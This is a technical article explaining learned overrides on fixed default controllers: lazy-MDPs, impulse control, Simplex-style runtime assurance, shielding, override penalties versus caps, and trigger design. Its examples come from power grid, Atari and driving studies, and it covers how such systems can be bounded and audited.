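# Learned overrides on a fixed default controller: when they act, how far they reach and how to audit them

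## What is a rare override on a fixed default?

A rare override on a fixed default divides control of a system between a fixed rule and a learned component. The rule makes nearly all the decisions, and the learned component replaces the rule's choice only when a particular test triggers it. The rule can be extremely simple, and in several systems it amounts to changing nothing.

One example is the controller that Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) trained in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* for a simulated transmission grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. Every five simulated minutes, the controller reads the load on each line as a share of that line's capacity. While the busiest line is below 90%, the controller does nothing unless it can return substations to their standard wiring without pushing any line past 80%. Above 90%, a neural network ranks 2,030 candidate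 changes to the wiring. The controller works down the ranking, simulates each candidate and carries out the first one that brings the busiest line back under 90%. If no candidate achieves this, the controller does nothing.

Waiting is risky here because the simulator disconnects any line that stays above 100% for three steps in a row. The power then shifts onto other lines, and the failures can cascade. With no intervention, the grid survived a median of 229 steps out of 2,016, or about 19 hours of a simulated week.

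The *default* in this controller is the fixed rule to do nothing or restore the standard wiring. The *trigger* is the test for taking over. Here it is a hand-written threshold, but designers can also train a trigger. The *override* is the learned component's action when it replaces the default's. De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, use the same arrangement with the threshold at 95% and call the trigger a "gate". They add that most successful methods in the grid-control competitions intervene only in hazardous situations. The exact threshold is set by trial, and the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds no general rule for choosing it.

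Write $d$ for the default, $o$ for the override, $g$ for the trigger and $s$ for the situation at the moment of decision. The behaviour that results from all three together, the *composite policy*, is then

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} d(s) & \text{if } g(s) = 0 \\ o(s) & \text{if } g(s) = 1 \end{cases}$$

In some designs, the trigger can take any value between 0 and 1, which is the probability of taking over. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) does this for chess and limits the expected share of moves that the machine overrides. The default there is a human player, so it isn't really fixed, but the algebra is the same.

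That share is the *intervention rate*, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which decisions it covers. In the grid example, the rate over all five-minute steps could differ greatly from the rate over steps with a line above 90%. The second rate would still be below 100%, because sometimes a line exceeds the threshold but no candidate passes the simulation.

### States, values and advantage

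The usual mathematical setting is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The default, the override and the composite are all policies.

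The *value* of a state under a policy, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the total future reward to expect from that state if the policy runs from then on. Rewards further away count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead shrinks by a factor $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The *action value*, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the same expectation when the system takes action $a$ once, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards:

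$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next state. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, start from these definitions and add one extra action, which hands the decision to a default policy. For an override on a default, the quantity to watch is the *advantage* of an action over the default,

$$A^{d}(s,a) = Q^{d}(s,a) - V^{d}(s)$$

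which measures how much better or worse the action is than following the default at that step, if the default continues afterwards.

In a made-up example, a power grid can be calm, strained or blacked out. Each step that begins with the power on earns 1 point. A blackout is permanent and earns nothing. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the default is to do nothing.

- A calm grid left alone stays calm, so its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10.
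- A strained grid left alone has an even chance of calming down or blacking out. Its value is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5.
- Rewiring a strained grid calms it nine times in ten and otherwise causes a blackout. The action value is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, so the advantage is 3.6.
- Rewiring a calm grid leaves it strained one time in five. The action value is 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5.5) = 9.19, against 10 for doing nothing, so the advantage is −0.81.

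A trigger that fires only in the strained state therefore gives a composite policy with a value of 9.1 from that state. Without the trigger, a policy that rewires at every step has a value of about 8.1 from the same state. The override is equally good in both policies, so the loss comes entirely from using it in calm conditions. A real designer has to estimate these values from data or simulation and decide how large an advantage outweighs the drawbacks of taking control.

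### Designs that look similar

The composite formula holds whichever component is learned, which causes some confusion. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) uses the same kind of gate with the roles swapped, so that a fixed policy overrides a learner. The field of *runtime assurance* also swaps the roles, with a learned controller that normally acts and a simpler, trusted one that takes over when the system is close to danger.

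Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a safe way to test new controllers on critical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied it to a small rover and to a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm must keep balanced upright. The neural controller runs in normal operation, which they call the "default" mode, the reverse of the usage above. A monitor watches the machine's state, switches to the simple controller when something looks wrong, and returns control once conditions are safe. For the pendulum, the monitor estimates the region from which the simple controller can still recover and must switch before the pendulum leaves it.

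*Shielding* works on single actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The shield can sit in front of the learner and offer it only safe actions, or sit behind it and correct only the unsafe ones. It must also rule out states from which a violation has become unavoidable, such as a car too close to a cliff to brake in time. The software described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds such a shield automatically for small grid worlds and masks unsafe actions at every step of training.

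*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim of a Simplex-style layer as limiting the learned controller's "operational authority", without trying to verify the controller in full. A rare override also limits a learned component, but mistakes in the trigger have opposite effects in the two designs. If the trigger fails to fire when it should, a Simplex system leaves the untrusted controller in charge when the safe one is needed, while a rare-override system leaves the known default in charge. If the trigger fires needlessly, a Simplex system loses some performance while the safe controller runs, but a rare-override system hands an ordinary situation to the learned component. An engineer who carries the habit of "when in doubt, switch" from a Simplex system to a rare-override system will therefore give the learned component control in the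 doubtful cases, where the default should keep it.

A controller can use both ideas. The grid controller of Hassouna and colleagues has a learned override on a passive default, followed by a simulation check that can reject all of the network's proposed actions.

*Residual policy learning* also begins with a fixed controller, but blends the learned part into it. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, add a learned correction $f$ to the base action:

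$$\pi(s) = d(s) + f(s)$$

They set the correction to zero at the start of training, so the combined policy begins as an exact copy of the base controller. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm must push a block to a target, and the hand-written controller assumes high friction. On a slippery table, it pushes the block off the edge. After a million simulator steps, the correction has fixed this error. Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, used a similar method on a physical arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without toppling them. Their hand-designed controller failed when the blocks started at varying angles, but the combined controller learned the task in under three hours.

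The correction can be any size, including zero, and in principle it is present at every step. No trigger marks the steps where the base controller acted alone, so a reviewer cannot exclude them. The method also needs actions that can be added together, which Jacq and colleagues point out restricts it to continuous control. For example, half a turn of a motor plus a small correction is a valid command, but two different substation switches cannot be added together.

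The remaining relative is training with a penalty for straying from a reference policy. The learner maximises reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of divergence, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions over actions. For a single decision the best penalised policy has a known form:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

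The probabilities of two available actions shift whenever their values differ at all. If the reference policy splits evenly between two actions, one of them is better by 0.1, and $\beta$ is 1, the probability of the better action rises from 50% to about 52.5%. The penalty punishes large departures heavily and small ones lightly, so the learner makes small changes in a great many states. Jacq and colleagues contrast their own method with a version of this penalty that keeps each policy close to the previous one during training. Their method produces policies that match the default exactly in some states and are unrestricted in the rest.

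### Why designers and overseers want the split

An override that agrees exactly with the default in most states is easier to review. People already know the default, often from years of running it, so they need to examine closely only the decisions where the override acted. If a grid override acted in 2% of steps, reviewers would have about 40 decisions to read for a week's operation instead of 2,016.

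Jacq and colleagues use video games to argue for this kind of review. In *Breakout*, where a paddle must return a ball, their agent lets a random default move the paddle most of the time and takes control only moments before the ball arrives. An expert can check whether those moments are sensible, and can compare the agent's score with the default's to see whether taking over was worthwhile. They distinguish this from explanation, because the takeovers show where control mattered but not why the agent chose a given move.

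Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, also want actions that operators can inspect and challenge, because a switching decision may set off cascading failures and be hard to justify afterwards. In tutoring software, *DICE* (2026) has a language model interrupt a student only when the log-probability of its best teaching action exceeds that of staying silent by a set margin. The paper says that this keeps the decision auditable and lets an operator control how readily the tutor steps in. Anyone can read and change the margin, but a trained network produces the probabilities being compared, so the margin gives an auditor only part of what they would want to know.

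Claims like this often conflate three properties. A composite policy is *auditable* if an outsider can establish, for any past decision, which component produced it, why the trigger did or didn't fire, and what the default would have done. It is *bounded* if there is a limit on how far the override can depart from the default, per action or in total, that holds whatever the learned component outputs. This limit is the override's *authority*. The policy is *predictable* if someone can forecast when the override will act and what it will do.

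An accurate log of a policy's past decisions may not show what it will do in new situations. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight networks on each of two standard control tasks, logged their behaviour and extracted condition–action rules from the logs. An exact replay could confirm that a log matched what had run, and the rule sets of different networks overlapped substantially, with an average similarity of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet on new states the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which Liu reports as indistinguishable from chance. This is a single-author preprint on toy problems, and none of its policies is an override on a default. It still gives a reason to test a trigger on new cases, even when its logged decisions look orderly.

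Readable rules do not limit what a learned controller can do either. Dmitruka and Freivalds compressed a neural grid controller into a deterministic decision tree with 100 leaves, small enough to inspect directly. In one test scenario, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks but briefly loaded a line above 120% of its capacity. They conclude that safety limits must come from outside the learned model, through hard filters on its actions and a fallback to conservative operation.

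Even a sound limit on each action may not limit the combined effect of many actions. Hassouna and colleagues' override can choose only from a fixed list, and each choice must first pass a simulation of the next step. But a week has 2,016 steps, and a series of individually acceptable rewirings can take the grid far from its standard layout. They found this fault in the greedy program that supplied their training data. The program relieved the current overload but could leave the grid in an unstable layout for later steps.

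## When is it worth departing from the default?

In a large share of states, some action will look slightly better to the learned component than the default's. If it took every such action, overrides would be common, and reviewers would no longer have the short list of decisions that made the design attractive. Designers can apply a penalty to each override, so that the learned component acts only when the gain exceeds the penalty, or they can limit it to a fixed number of overrides. Many systems do both.

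### A price on every override

Jacq and colleagues built the charge into the decision process itself. In their *lazy-MDP*, the extra "lazy" action that hands a step to the default is free, and every other action costs a penalty $\eta$. If $d$ is the default and $\bar a$ the lazy action, the reward becomes

$$r_+(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) - \eta & \text{for any ordinary action } a \\ \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim d}\left[r(s,a')\right] & \text{for the lazy action } \bar a \end{cases}$$

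The agent incurs the penalty $\eta$ whenever it takes control, even if it picks the same action as the default, so it gains nothing by taking control in those cases. The result is still an MDP, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it without modification. An agent that takes control at every step incurs a total discounted penalty of $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 points when $\eta$ is 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

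Whether a particular step is worth the penalty depends on the *lazy-gap*, the value of the best action minus the expected value of the default's choice:

$$G(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim d}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose that three actions have values of 10, 6 and 2, and the default picks among them at random. The default's choice is worth 6 on average, so the gap between it and the best action is 4. In another state the values are 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, which average 4.9, so the gap is 0.1. With a penalty of $\eta = 1$ for taking control, the agent would gain 3 points by acting in the first state and lose 0.9 by acting in the second. It therefore acts in the first and leaves the second to the default, even though it can identify the best action in both.

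Jacq and colleagues prove that the optimal policy in a lazy-MDP follows this rule, taking control exactly where the gap exceeds $\eta$. They consider a learner that repeatedly updates its action values, assuming it will follow the rule at the next step. Each update shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so all starting points converge on the same values, which are those of the optimal policy.

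The action values in the gap assume that the agent will keep following its own best policy, penalties included. The advantage $A^d$ defined earlier assumes that the default resumes after one override, so the two can disagree. For example, a fault might take two switching operations in a row to repair. The full repair is worth 10 points, half a repair is worth nothing, and the default never switches anything. The first switch has no value under $A^d$, because the default won't make the second. The lazy agent takes its own second switch into account. If $\eta$ is 4 and there is no discounting, the second switch is worth 6 after its penalty. The first switch therefore has a gap of 6, which exceeds $\eta$, and the agent makes both. If $\eta$ is 6, the second switch is worth only 4 after its penalty, so the gap for the first is below $\eta$ and the agent never starts the repair. It would still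 finish a repair that someone else had started.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) tries out single overrides to train a trigger for a controller that can override a tool-using AI agent. To label a decision, the method copies the episode at that point, forces one intervention for one turn, and lets the original agent finish. The paper acknowledges that these labels do not directly capture the cumulative effect of repeated overrides. As a safeguard, if the controller proposes the same kind of intervention three times in a row, it hands the rest of the episode back to the original agent.

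### The range of useful prices

If the penalty is too high the agent never acts, and if it is too low the agent always acts. Jacq and colleagues derive both limits. The upper one is the largest lazy-gap under the default's own action values:

$$\eta_{\max} = \max_s \left( \max_a Q^d(s,a) - V^d(s) \right)$$

$\eta_{\max}$ is the largest advantage over the default in any state. In the previous section's made-up power grid, rewiring a strained grid had an advantage of 3.6 and rewiring a calm one did harm, so $\eta_{\max}$ is 3.6. If the penalty for overriding is 3.6 or more, the best policy is to leave everything to the default.

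The lower limit takes more work, because an agent that always acts also pays for all its later actions. Let $Q^*$ be the action values under the best policy $\pi^*$ for the original task, with no penalties. Let $Z(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of steps before the episode ends, if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi^*$. Then

$$\eta_{\min} = \min_s \frac{\max_a Q^*(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim d}\left[Q^*(s,a)\right]}{1 + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^*}\left[Z(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim d}\left[Z(s,a)\right]}$$

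The numerator is what the agent gives up by letting the default take one step. The denominator is the number of penalties this avoids, which is one for the current step plus any difference in how many penalized steps remain. If the default's choice tends to end the episode sooner, the denominator is larger than 1 and the limit falls. In a task that never ends, the denominator is exactly 1.

If the default is optimal in at least one state, the numerator is zero in that state, so $\eta_{\min} = 0$. Most defaults that people trust with real equipment probably meet this condition. For them, any positive $\eta$ leaves some states to the default, and the designer only has to avoid setting it too high.

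The upper limit is also easier to estimate. A designer can run the default, learn its action values by a standard method and take the largest gap found. Estimating the lower limit requires the optimal values of the original task, which are usually unknown.

Neither limit gives the intervention rate. Between them, the theory guarantees only that an optimal agent acts in some states and defers in others. The share of steps on which it acts depends on how often those states come up, so a designer who wants overrides on 2% of steps has to train with several action penalties and measure the rate for each. The direction of the penalty's effect is predictable. Mguni (2024), in *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs*, extends action penalties to two opposing players and finds that higher penalties restrict each player to acting in fewer states, the ones where acting brings larger gains.

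### What lazy agents learned to control

Jacq and colleagues began with a small grid world in which an agent must cross three rivers on slippery bridges. It loses 100 points for falling in and earns 1 for reaching the goal. The default was optimal everywhere except on the bridges, where it moved at random. For every penalty on taking control between zero and $\eta_{\max}$, the gap was positive only on the bridges, so an optimal agent takes control only there. The experimenters chose where to put the default's faults, so the result is a check on the mathematics and doesn't show that the method can find unknown faults.

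In the second task, the default chose actions completely at random. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, with no reward until the end. As the penalty for overriding the default rose from 0.008 to 0.02 and then 0.05, the agent took control in fewer states. At 0.05, it did so only to pass from one room to the next and near the treasure.

They also compared the lazy-gap on this task with two older measures of how much a state matters. The difference between the best and second-best actions marked every state along the optimal route equally. The difference between the best and worst actions mostly reflected how close the reward was. Only the lazy-gap picked out the key, the doorways and the treasure. The difference between the best and second-best actions can also miss states where the default does poorly. If two actions are worth 10 and a third is worth 2, this difference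 is zero, but a random default loses 2.7 points on average.

A variant of the task added a distracting apple worth a small reward. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error, mostly learned to take the apple. With a penalty of 0.03 for taking control, the agent moved at random for longer, found the treasure and learned the optimal route, averaged over 100 runs. With a penalty of 0.05, it never took control. The same penalty had produced a sensible policy in the version without the apple, which the experimenters solved by direct calculation. A penalty that works for one task and training method may therefore stop the agent from ever overriding the default in another.

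The largest experiments used six Atari video games that researchers had classed as hard to explore. The default again moved at random, and the experimenters tried penalties from 0.005 to 0.2 for departing from it, with three training runs for each setting. They reported scores as a percentage of the score that a standard deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, achieves with full control.

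| Game | Share of steps controlled | Score relative to DQN |
|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | under 10% | almost 100% |
| *Private Eye* | 20% | over 100% |
| *Zaxxon* | under 30% | 80% |

In *Frostbite*, agents with low penalties reached 200% of the DQN score. Three runs is a small sample for games whose scores vary a lot between runs. Matching DQN is also a modest standard on games chosen because learners explore them badly. Some of the improvement may come from the extra random movement, as it did with the apple.

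These results show that in some games most individual choices hardly matter. A large gap means that the choice of action matters when the default is random, but that the default is about to make a mistake when it is competent. The earlier state with values of 10, 6 and 2 has a gap of 4 under a random default and 0 under a default that already picks the best action. Similarly, a good *Breakout* program may need no override at the moments when the lazy agent took over from its random default. So a controlled share of 10% over a random default doesn't predict how often an override would act over a competent one, or how much it would gain.

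An extended version of the paper added pretrained defaults on Atari, and Jacq and colleagues report competitive scores when the agent controls only a limited subset of states, though they describe these defaults as suboptimal. A grid operator's procedures or a tuned database configuration leave less room for improvement, so errors in the estimated values matter more. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so a learned agent will often estimate a positive gap where the true gap is zero, as it is in most states when the default is competent. The penalty for overriding the default then also serves as a margin for error, and a designer who bases it only on the burden of intervening may set it too low.

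The default must also stay the same for the gap to keep its meaning. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent chooses between leaving a robot under its current policy and calling one of two kinds of automated help. That policy is still being trained, using transitions recorded under every mode of control. Reasons for intervening may stop applying as the policy changes, so the system has to keep testing how good the policy has become, which would be unnecessary with a fixed default.

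### Deciding whether to act and what to do

The idea of attaching a cost to each action is older than lazy-MDPs. *Impulse control* is a branch of control theory for systems that are adjusted only occasionally, at a cost each time, such as a share portfolio with a broker's fee on every trade. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines an impulse strategy as a sequence of intervention times, each with an action attached. Never intervening is the strategy whose first intervention time is infinite. *Primal-dual programs for the constrained optimal impulse control* (2025) turns the problem into an MDP in which each action specifies how long to wait and what to do when the wait is over. The fixed part of the cost matters most, because without it tiny actions could cost almost nothing, and the best strategy may be to take them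 all the time.

*Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) introduced impulse control to reinforcement learning with a method called LICRA, whose default is to do nothing. A "what" policy proposes an action, and a separate "whether" policy decides whether to carry it out. The two train at the same time, but the "what" policy learns only from the steps on which it was allowed to act, so it isn't trained to find the best action in states where no action is worth its cost.

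The value of a state is the better of two options, acting now or waiting one step:

$$V(s) = \max\left\{ \max_a \left[ r(s,a) - c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s') \right],\;\; r(s,0) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s') \right\}$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the action and 0 stands for doing nothing. $V(s)$ can never fall below the value of acting now, and the agent should act when the two are equal. Mguni and colleagues call this test an "obstacle condition". If the cost is the same for every action, the condition is the lazy-gap rule with doing nothing as the default. In LICRA, the cost can also depend on the action and the state. For example, large corrections can have a higher cost than small ones, which gives the designer some influence over the size of overrides as well as their number.

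LICRA was tested on three simulated problems and compared with PPO and SAC, two widely used learning algorithms. One version of LICRA used PPO for both policies, and the other used SAC for the "whether" policy and PPO for the "what" policy.

| Task | Training runs | LICRA with PPO | PPO alone | LICRA with SAC | SAC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 20 | 26.40 | 19.60 | – | – |
| Highway driving | 5 | 2.63 | 0.24 | 1.75 | 0.37 |
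| Lunar Lander | 6 | 58.84 | 49.77 | 98.03 | 61.20 |

In the portfolio task, the agent could move 10% of its holding in either the risky or the safe asset into the other, for a fee of 1 per move. In the highway task, it received a penalty whenever it accelerated or braked, equal to a fixed amount plus the square of the acceleration. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must touch down softly between two flags, each action carried a penalty of 5 points.

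LICRA scored higher than its underlying learning algorithm alone in every comparison. The size of the gain on the highway is probably partly due to the set-up. An ordinary learner that outputs a continuous acceleration will almost never output exactly zero, so it incurs the fixed penalty at nearly every step, whereas LICRA has an explicit option to do nothing. Mguni and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the result. In Lunar Lander, LICRA with PPO scored slightly below plain SAC, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered about as much as the use of LICRA.

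Two further experiments test selectivity more directly. In one, a car had to stop within a target zone on a 500-unit lane, with a penalty for braking. LICRA's lead over PPO was largest when the zone covered 10% of the lane and shrank as the zone grew, but LICRA still led when the zone covered the whole lane. In the other, the penalty for driving slowly differed across three zones. As the penalty for accelerating rose, the agent reserved acceleration for the zone where slow driving was penalized most. All of these are small simulations, and the comparisons are with the standard learners of 2022. Later work has drawn more on LICRA's formal ideas than on its scores.

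### A price or a cap

LICRA can also work under a cap of $k$ actions. The state gains a variable, $z$, which starts at $k$ and falls by one with each action. The policy can therefore depend on how many actions remain, and the problem is still an MDP. If $z$ falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the normal reward.

Mguni and colleagues say the resulting budget is satisfied "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. This is true of an optimal policy when the penalty is large enough, but nothing outside the network blocks further actions once the budget is used up, so a badly trained policy can exceed it. In their budget experiment, a car had a limited supply of fuel and a large penalty for running out. LICRA learned faster and more consistently than the alternatives, most of which learned nothing.

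*Learning When to Refine* (2026) enforces its correction budget from outside the learned policy. At each step of a simulated physical process, the controller chooses to make 0, 1, 2 or 4 local corrections. Before each choice, the software removes any option that would make the budget impossible to meet. The limit therefore holds however badly the policy has learned, and nobody has to tune a penalty. The method also forces the controller to use the whole budget, because the experimenters wanted to compare strategies that make the same number of corrections. For a rare override, the software should remove only the options that would exceed the budget, so that the controller can leave it unused.

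A hypothetical two-day example shows the difference between a penalty for each override and a cap on the number of overrides. Each day, an override is worth either 4 points or 1 point, with equal probability, and the controller sees the value before deciding whether to override.

- With a price of 2 per override, the controller acts on every 4-point day. It makes one override on average and gains 4 points before charges. A quarter of the time it acts on both days.
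- With a cap of one override, the controller acts on the first day if the gain is 4. If the gain is 1, it waits, because an unused override is worth 2.5 on average the next day. It gains 3.25 points and never acts twice.

A penalty on each override gains more than a cap does from the same average number of overrides, because it lets the controller act twice when overriding is worthwhile on both days. The cap gains 0.75 points less but makes the number of overrides certain.

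Under a cap, using the override also gives up a later chance to use it, and the value of that chance changes over time. In this example, using it on the first day gives up the 2.5 points it could have earned on the second, while using it on the second day gives up nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) considers an assistant with several budgets and represents each one by a fixed "shadow price", an economists' term for an amount subtracted from the advantage of intervening. The assistant first intervenes when the advantage that remains after these subtractions becomes positive. Shadow prices don't apply to actions that need a person's consent, so no expected gain can substitute for that consent.

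When overrides are capped, the gain needed to justify one depends on how many remain and how much of the period is left. The same situation can lead to an override on Monday and none on Thursday only because fewer overrides remain, so a log that omits the remaining number will make the controller look inconsistent to an auditor. Near the end of the period, the controller will use leftover overrides for trivial gains because saving them has no benefit. A designer can prevent this by combining the cap with a small penalty for each override. Aircraft collision-avoidance logic uses a penalty for each alert.

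The choice between a penalty on each override and a cap on their number matters most when conditions change. Suppose the controller starts to estimate that overriding the default would gain 4 points every day. With a penalty of 2 points, it will now override every day. If the gains are real, that is the right response, and a cap would cause missed triggers at the worst time. If the estimates are wrong, perhaps because a sensor has failed, the penalty offers no protection, because the controller weighs it against those estimates. A cap limits overrides in either case, which makes it possible to bound the total harm they can do. An overseer who doubts the learned component's estimates should therefore want a cap, even if it reduces performance somewhat.

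A limit on the long-run average is weaker than a cap. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tests a method for choosing among several controllers while keeping average discomfort, measured in kelvin-hours per day, within a limit. The average exceeded the limit while the method was still learning how much discomfort each controller caused, which is when an overseer would most want a limit to hold. With a limit of 30, the average settled at the limit within about 600 rounds, and with a limit of 20 it took about 1,500. After 20,000 rounds, it was within 2% of the limit in every run.

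*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) sorts methods for handling budgets in language-model agents into four groups. One group stops the agent at the limit or assigns a fixed outcome for crossing it, as LICRA does. Another penalises resource use from the first action, as a lazy-MDP does. A third penalises the agent according to how far it exceeds the budget. The fourth learns a separate penalty weight for each budget from how often the agent exceeds it.

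A designer can also train the controller without a penalty on overrides. *A Score Is Not a Policy* (2026) sets $\eta$ to zero while training a controller that decides when to revise a plan, then adjusts the trigger's threshold on separate data until it produces the desired number of interventions. This makes the intervention rate easy to change without retraining, and an overseer can read the threshold as a single number. However, the policy has not been trained to plan around a limited supply of overrides.

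Penalties and caps on overrides both rest on the assumption that good timing helps, and the evidence for that varies. In *A Score Is Not a Policy*, two fixed schedules each allowed exactly two plans per episode, and moving the second plan later raised accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) found a much larger effect with a system that learns when to ask a more powerful model for help. On one type of task, the system succeeded 30% of the time without help and 67.5% of the time with help at every step, which took 7.8 interventions per task. At its middle setting, the learned trigger reached 62.5% with an average of 1.0 intervention per task, compared with 47.5% for random timing with an average of 1.1. All the success rates are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 tasks of each type, so the learned trigger's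 lead over random timing may amount to six tasks.

On pick-and-place tasks in the same experiment, the learned trigger used 1.6 interventions per task, well above the 0.9 that the method had predicted. It matched the 60% success rate of constant help.

Limiting the number of overrides can also change which kind the system chooses. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) trained a controller to regulate blood glucose with a fixed allowance of activations, whose effects were either brief or long-lasting. The long-lasting kind made up 19.6% of activations with an allowance of 200 and about 41% with 100 or 50, because a lasting effect is more useful when activations are scarce. The total lingering effect still fell as the allowance shrank, from 0.211 to 0.099 on the paper's scale, but the average effect per activation rose. A designer who caps only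 the number of overrides should therefore expect the remaining ones to have larger effects, and may need to limit their size and duration as well.

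## How does the system recognise the cases that need an override?

A penalty or a cap sets how large a gain an override must offer. The trigger still has to estimate whether a particular case offers that gain, using only what the system can measure at the time.

### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger compares one measured quantity with a chosen threshold, as the grid controller does with line loading at 90%. Anyone can read the rule, and an auditor with a record of the readings can work out when it fired. But the quantity is only a proxy for the danger, so the trigger can fire on a line at 92% that is about to recover as demand falls and miss a line at 85% that is one fault away from a cascade.

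A learned classifier combines many measurements into a score, and the trigger fires when the score passes a cut-off. Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, trained a controller that outputs a proposed move and a number between 0 and 1 for whether to take control. A classifier can detect combinations of signs that nobody would think to write down. But it needs examples of cases that did and didn't need an override, and it is hard to tell from the network why it gave a particular score.

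An uncertainty estimate measures how familiar the situation is. A common method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs differ. The outputs tend to differ more where training data were scarce. With a rare override, a large difference is a reason not to trigger it, whereas in a Simplex system it is a reason to switch back to the baseline controller. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

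The last kind compares the estimated value of the override's action with that of the default's, as the lazy-gap does. It is the only one of the four that directly estimates the gain from overriding, so its reliability depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### Different actions or different values

An override could instead act whenever the two components choose different actions, which requires no value estimates. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with one that uses value estimates, mainly in a driving simulator. The study's setup differs from a rare override on a fixed default because a pretrained, frozen teacher policy takes over from a student that is still learning.

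The action-based trigger fires when the student would be unlikely to choose what the teacher would choose. The value-based trigger fires when

$$V^{T}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim S}\left[Q^{T}(s,a)\right] > \varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the teacher and $S$ the student. The left side is the expected loss from letting the student take one step before the teacher continues. Suppose that a student wants to overtake a slow car and a cautious teacher would stay behind it. The action-based trigger fires because the two disagree, so the car never overtakes. The value-based trigger lets the student go ahead if overtaking has a high enough expected return.

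Xue and colleagues' method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), uses the value-based trigger and adds an uncertainty test that gives the teacher control when ten value networks disagree too much. The teacher's share of all driving steps fell quickly once the student began to drive, but it stayed high throughout training under EGPO, an earlier method with an action-based trigger.

The type of trigger doesn't explain the whole difference. Xue and colleagues chose TS2C's thresholds to keep the average intervention rate below 5% of steps, and they penalised the student for situations that made the teacher intervene. TS2C performed poorly when they gave it an action-based trigger. With mediocre teachers, TS2C's students drove better than their teachers and much better than EGPO's students. These results come from four training runs per method. EGPO did best on one task, balancing a pendulum,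 where an action is a single number and the teacher's choice was already close to the best one.

They also prove that, if the value estimates are accurate, each step the value-based trigger leaves to the student loses at most $\varepsilon$, so the total discounted loss relative to the teacher is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The corresponding bound for the action-based trigger grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At their discount factor of 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000. Even the better bound is loose, because with their $\varepsilon$ of 1.2 it allows a loss of 120 points, six times the bonus for reaching the destination.

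The same reasoning applies when a learned component overrides a fixed default. In the earlier state with action values of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, an action-based trigger would fire even if the override's choice were only 0.1 better than the default's. Its intervention rate is the rate at which the two choices differ, which can be high even when the actions have nearly equal values.

### Why most firings can be wrong

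Suppose that 1 case in 1,000 needs an override, and that the trigger fires in 99% of the cases that need one (its sensitivity) and 1% of the cases that don't (its false-positive rate). Out of 100,000 cases, 100 need an override, and the trigger fires in 99 of them. It also fires in 999 of the other 99,900, so only 99 of its 1,098 firings, or about 9%, are correct.

In general, if $p$ is the share of cases that need an override, $h$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

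$$\text{share of firings that are correct} = \frac{h\,p}{h\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

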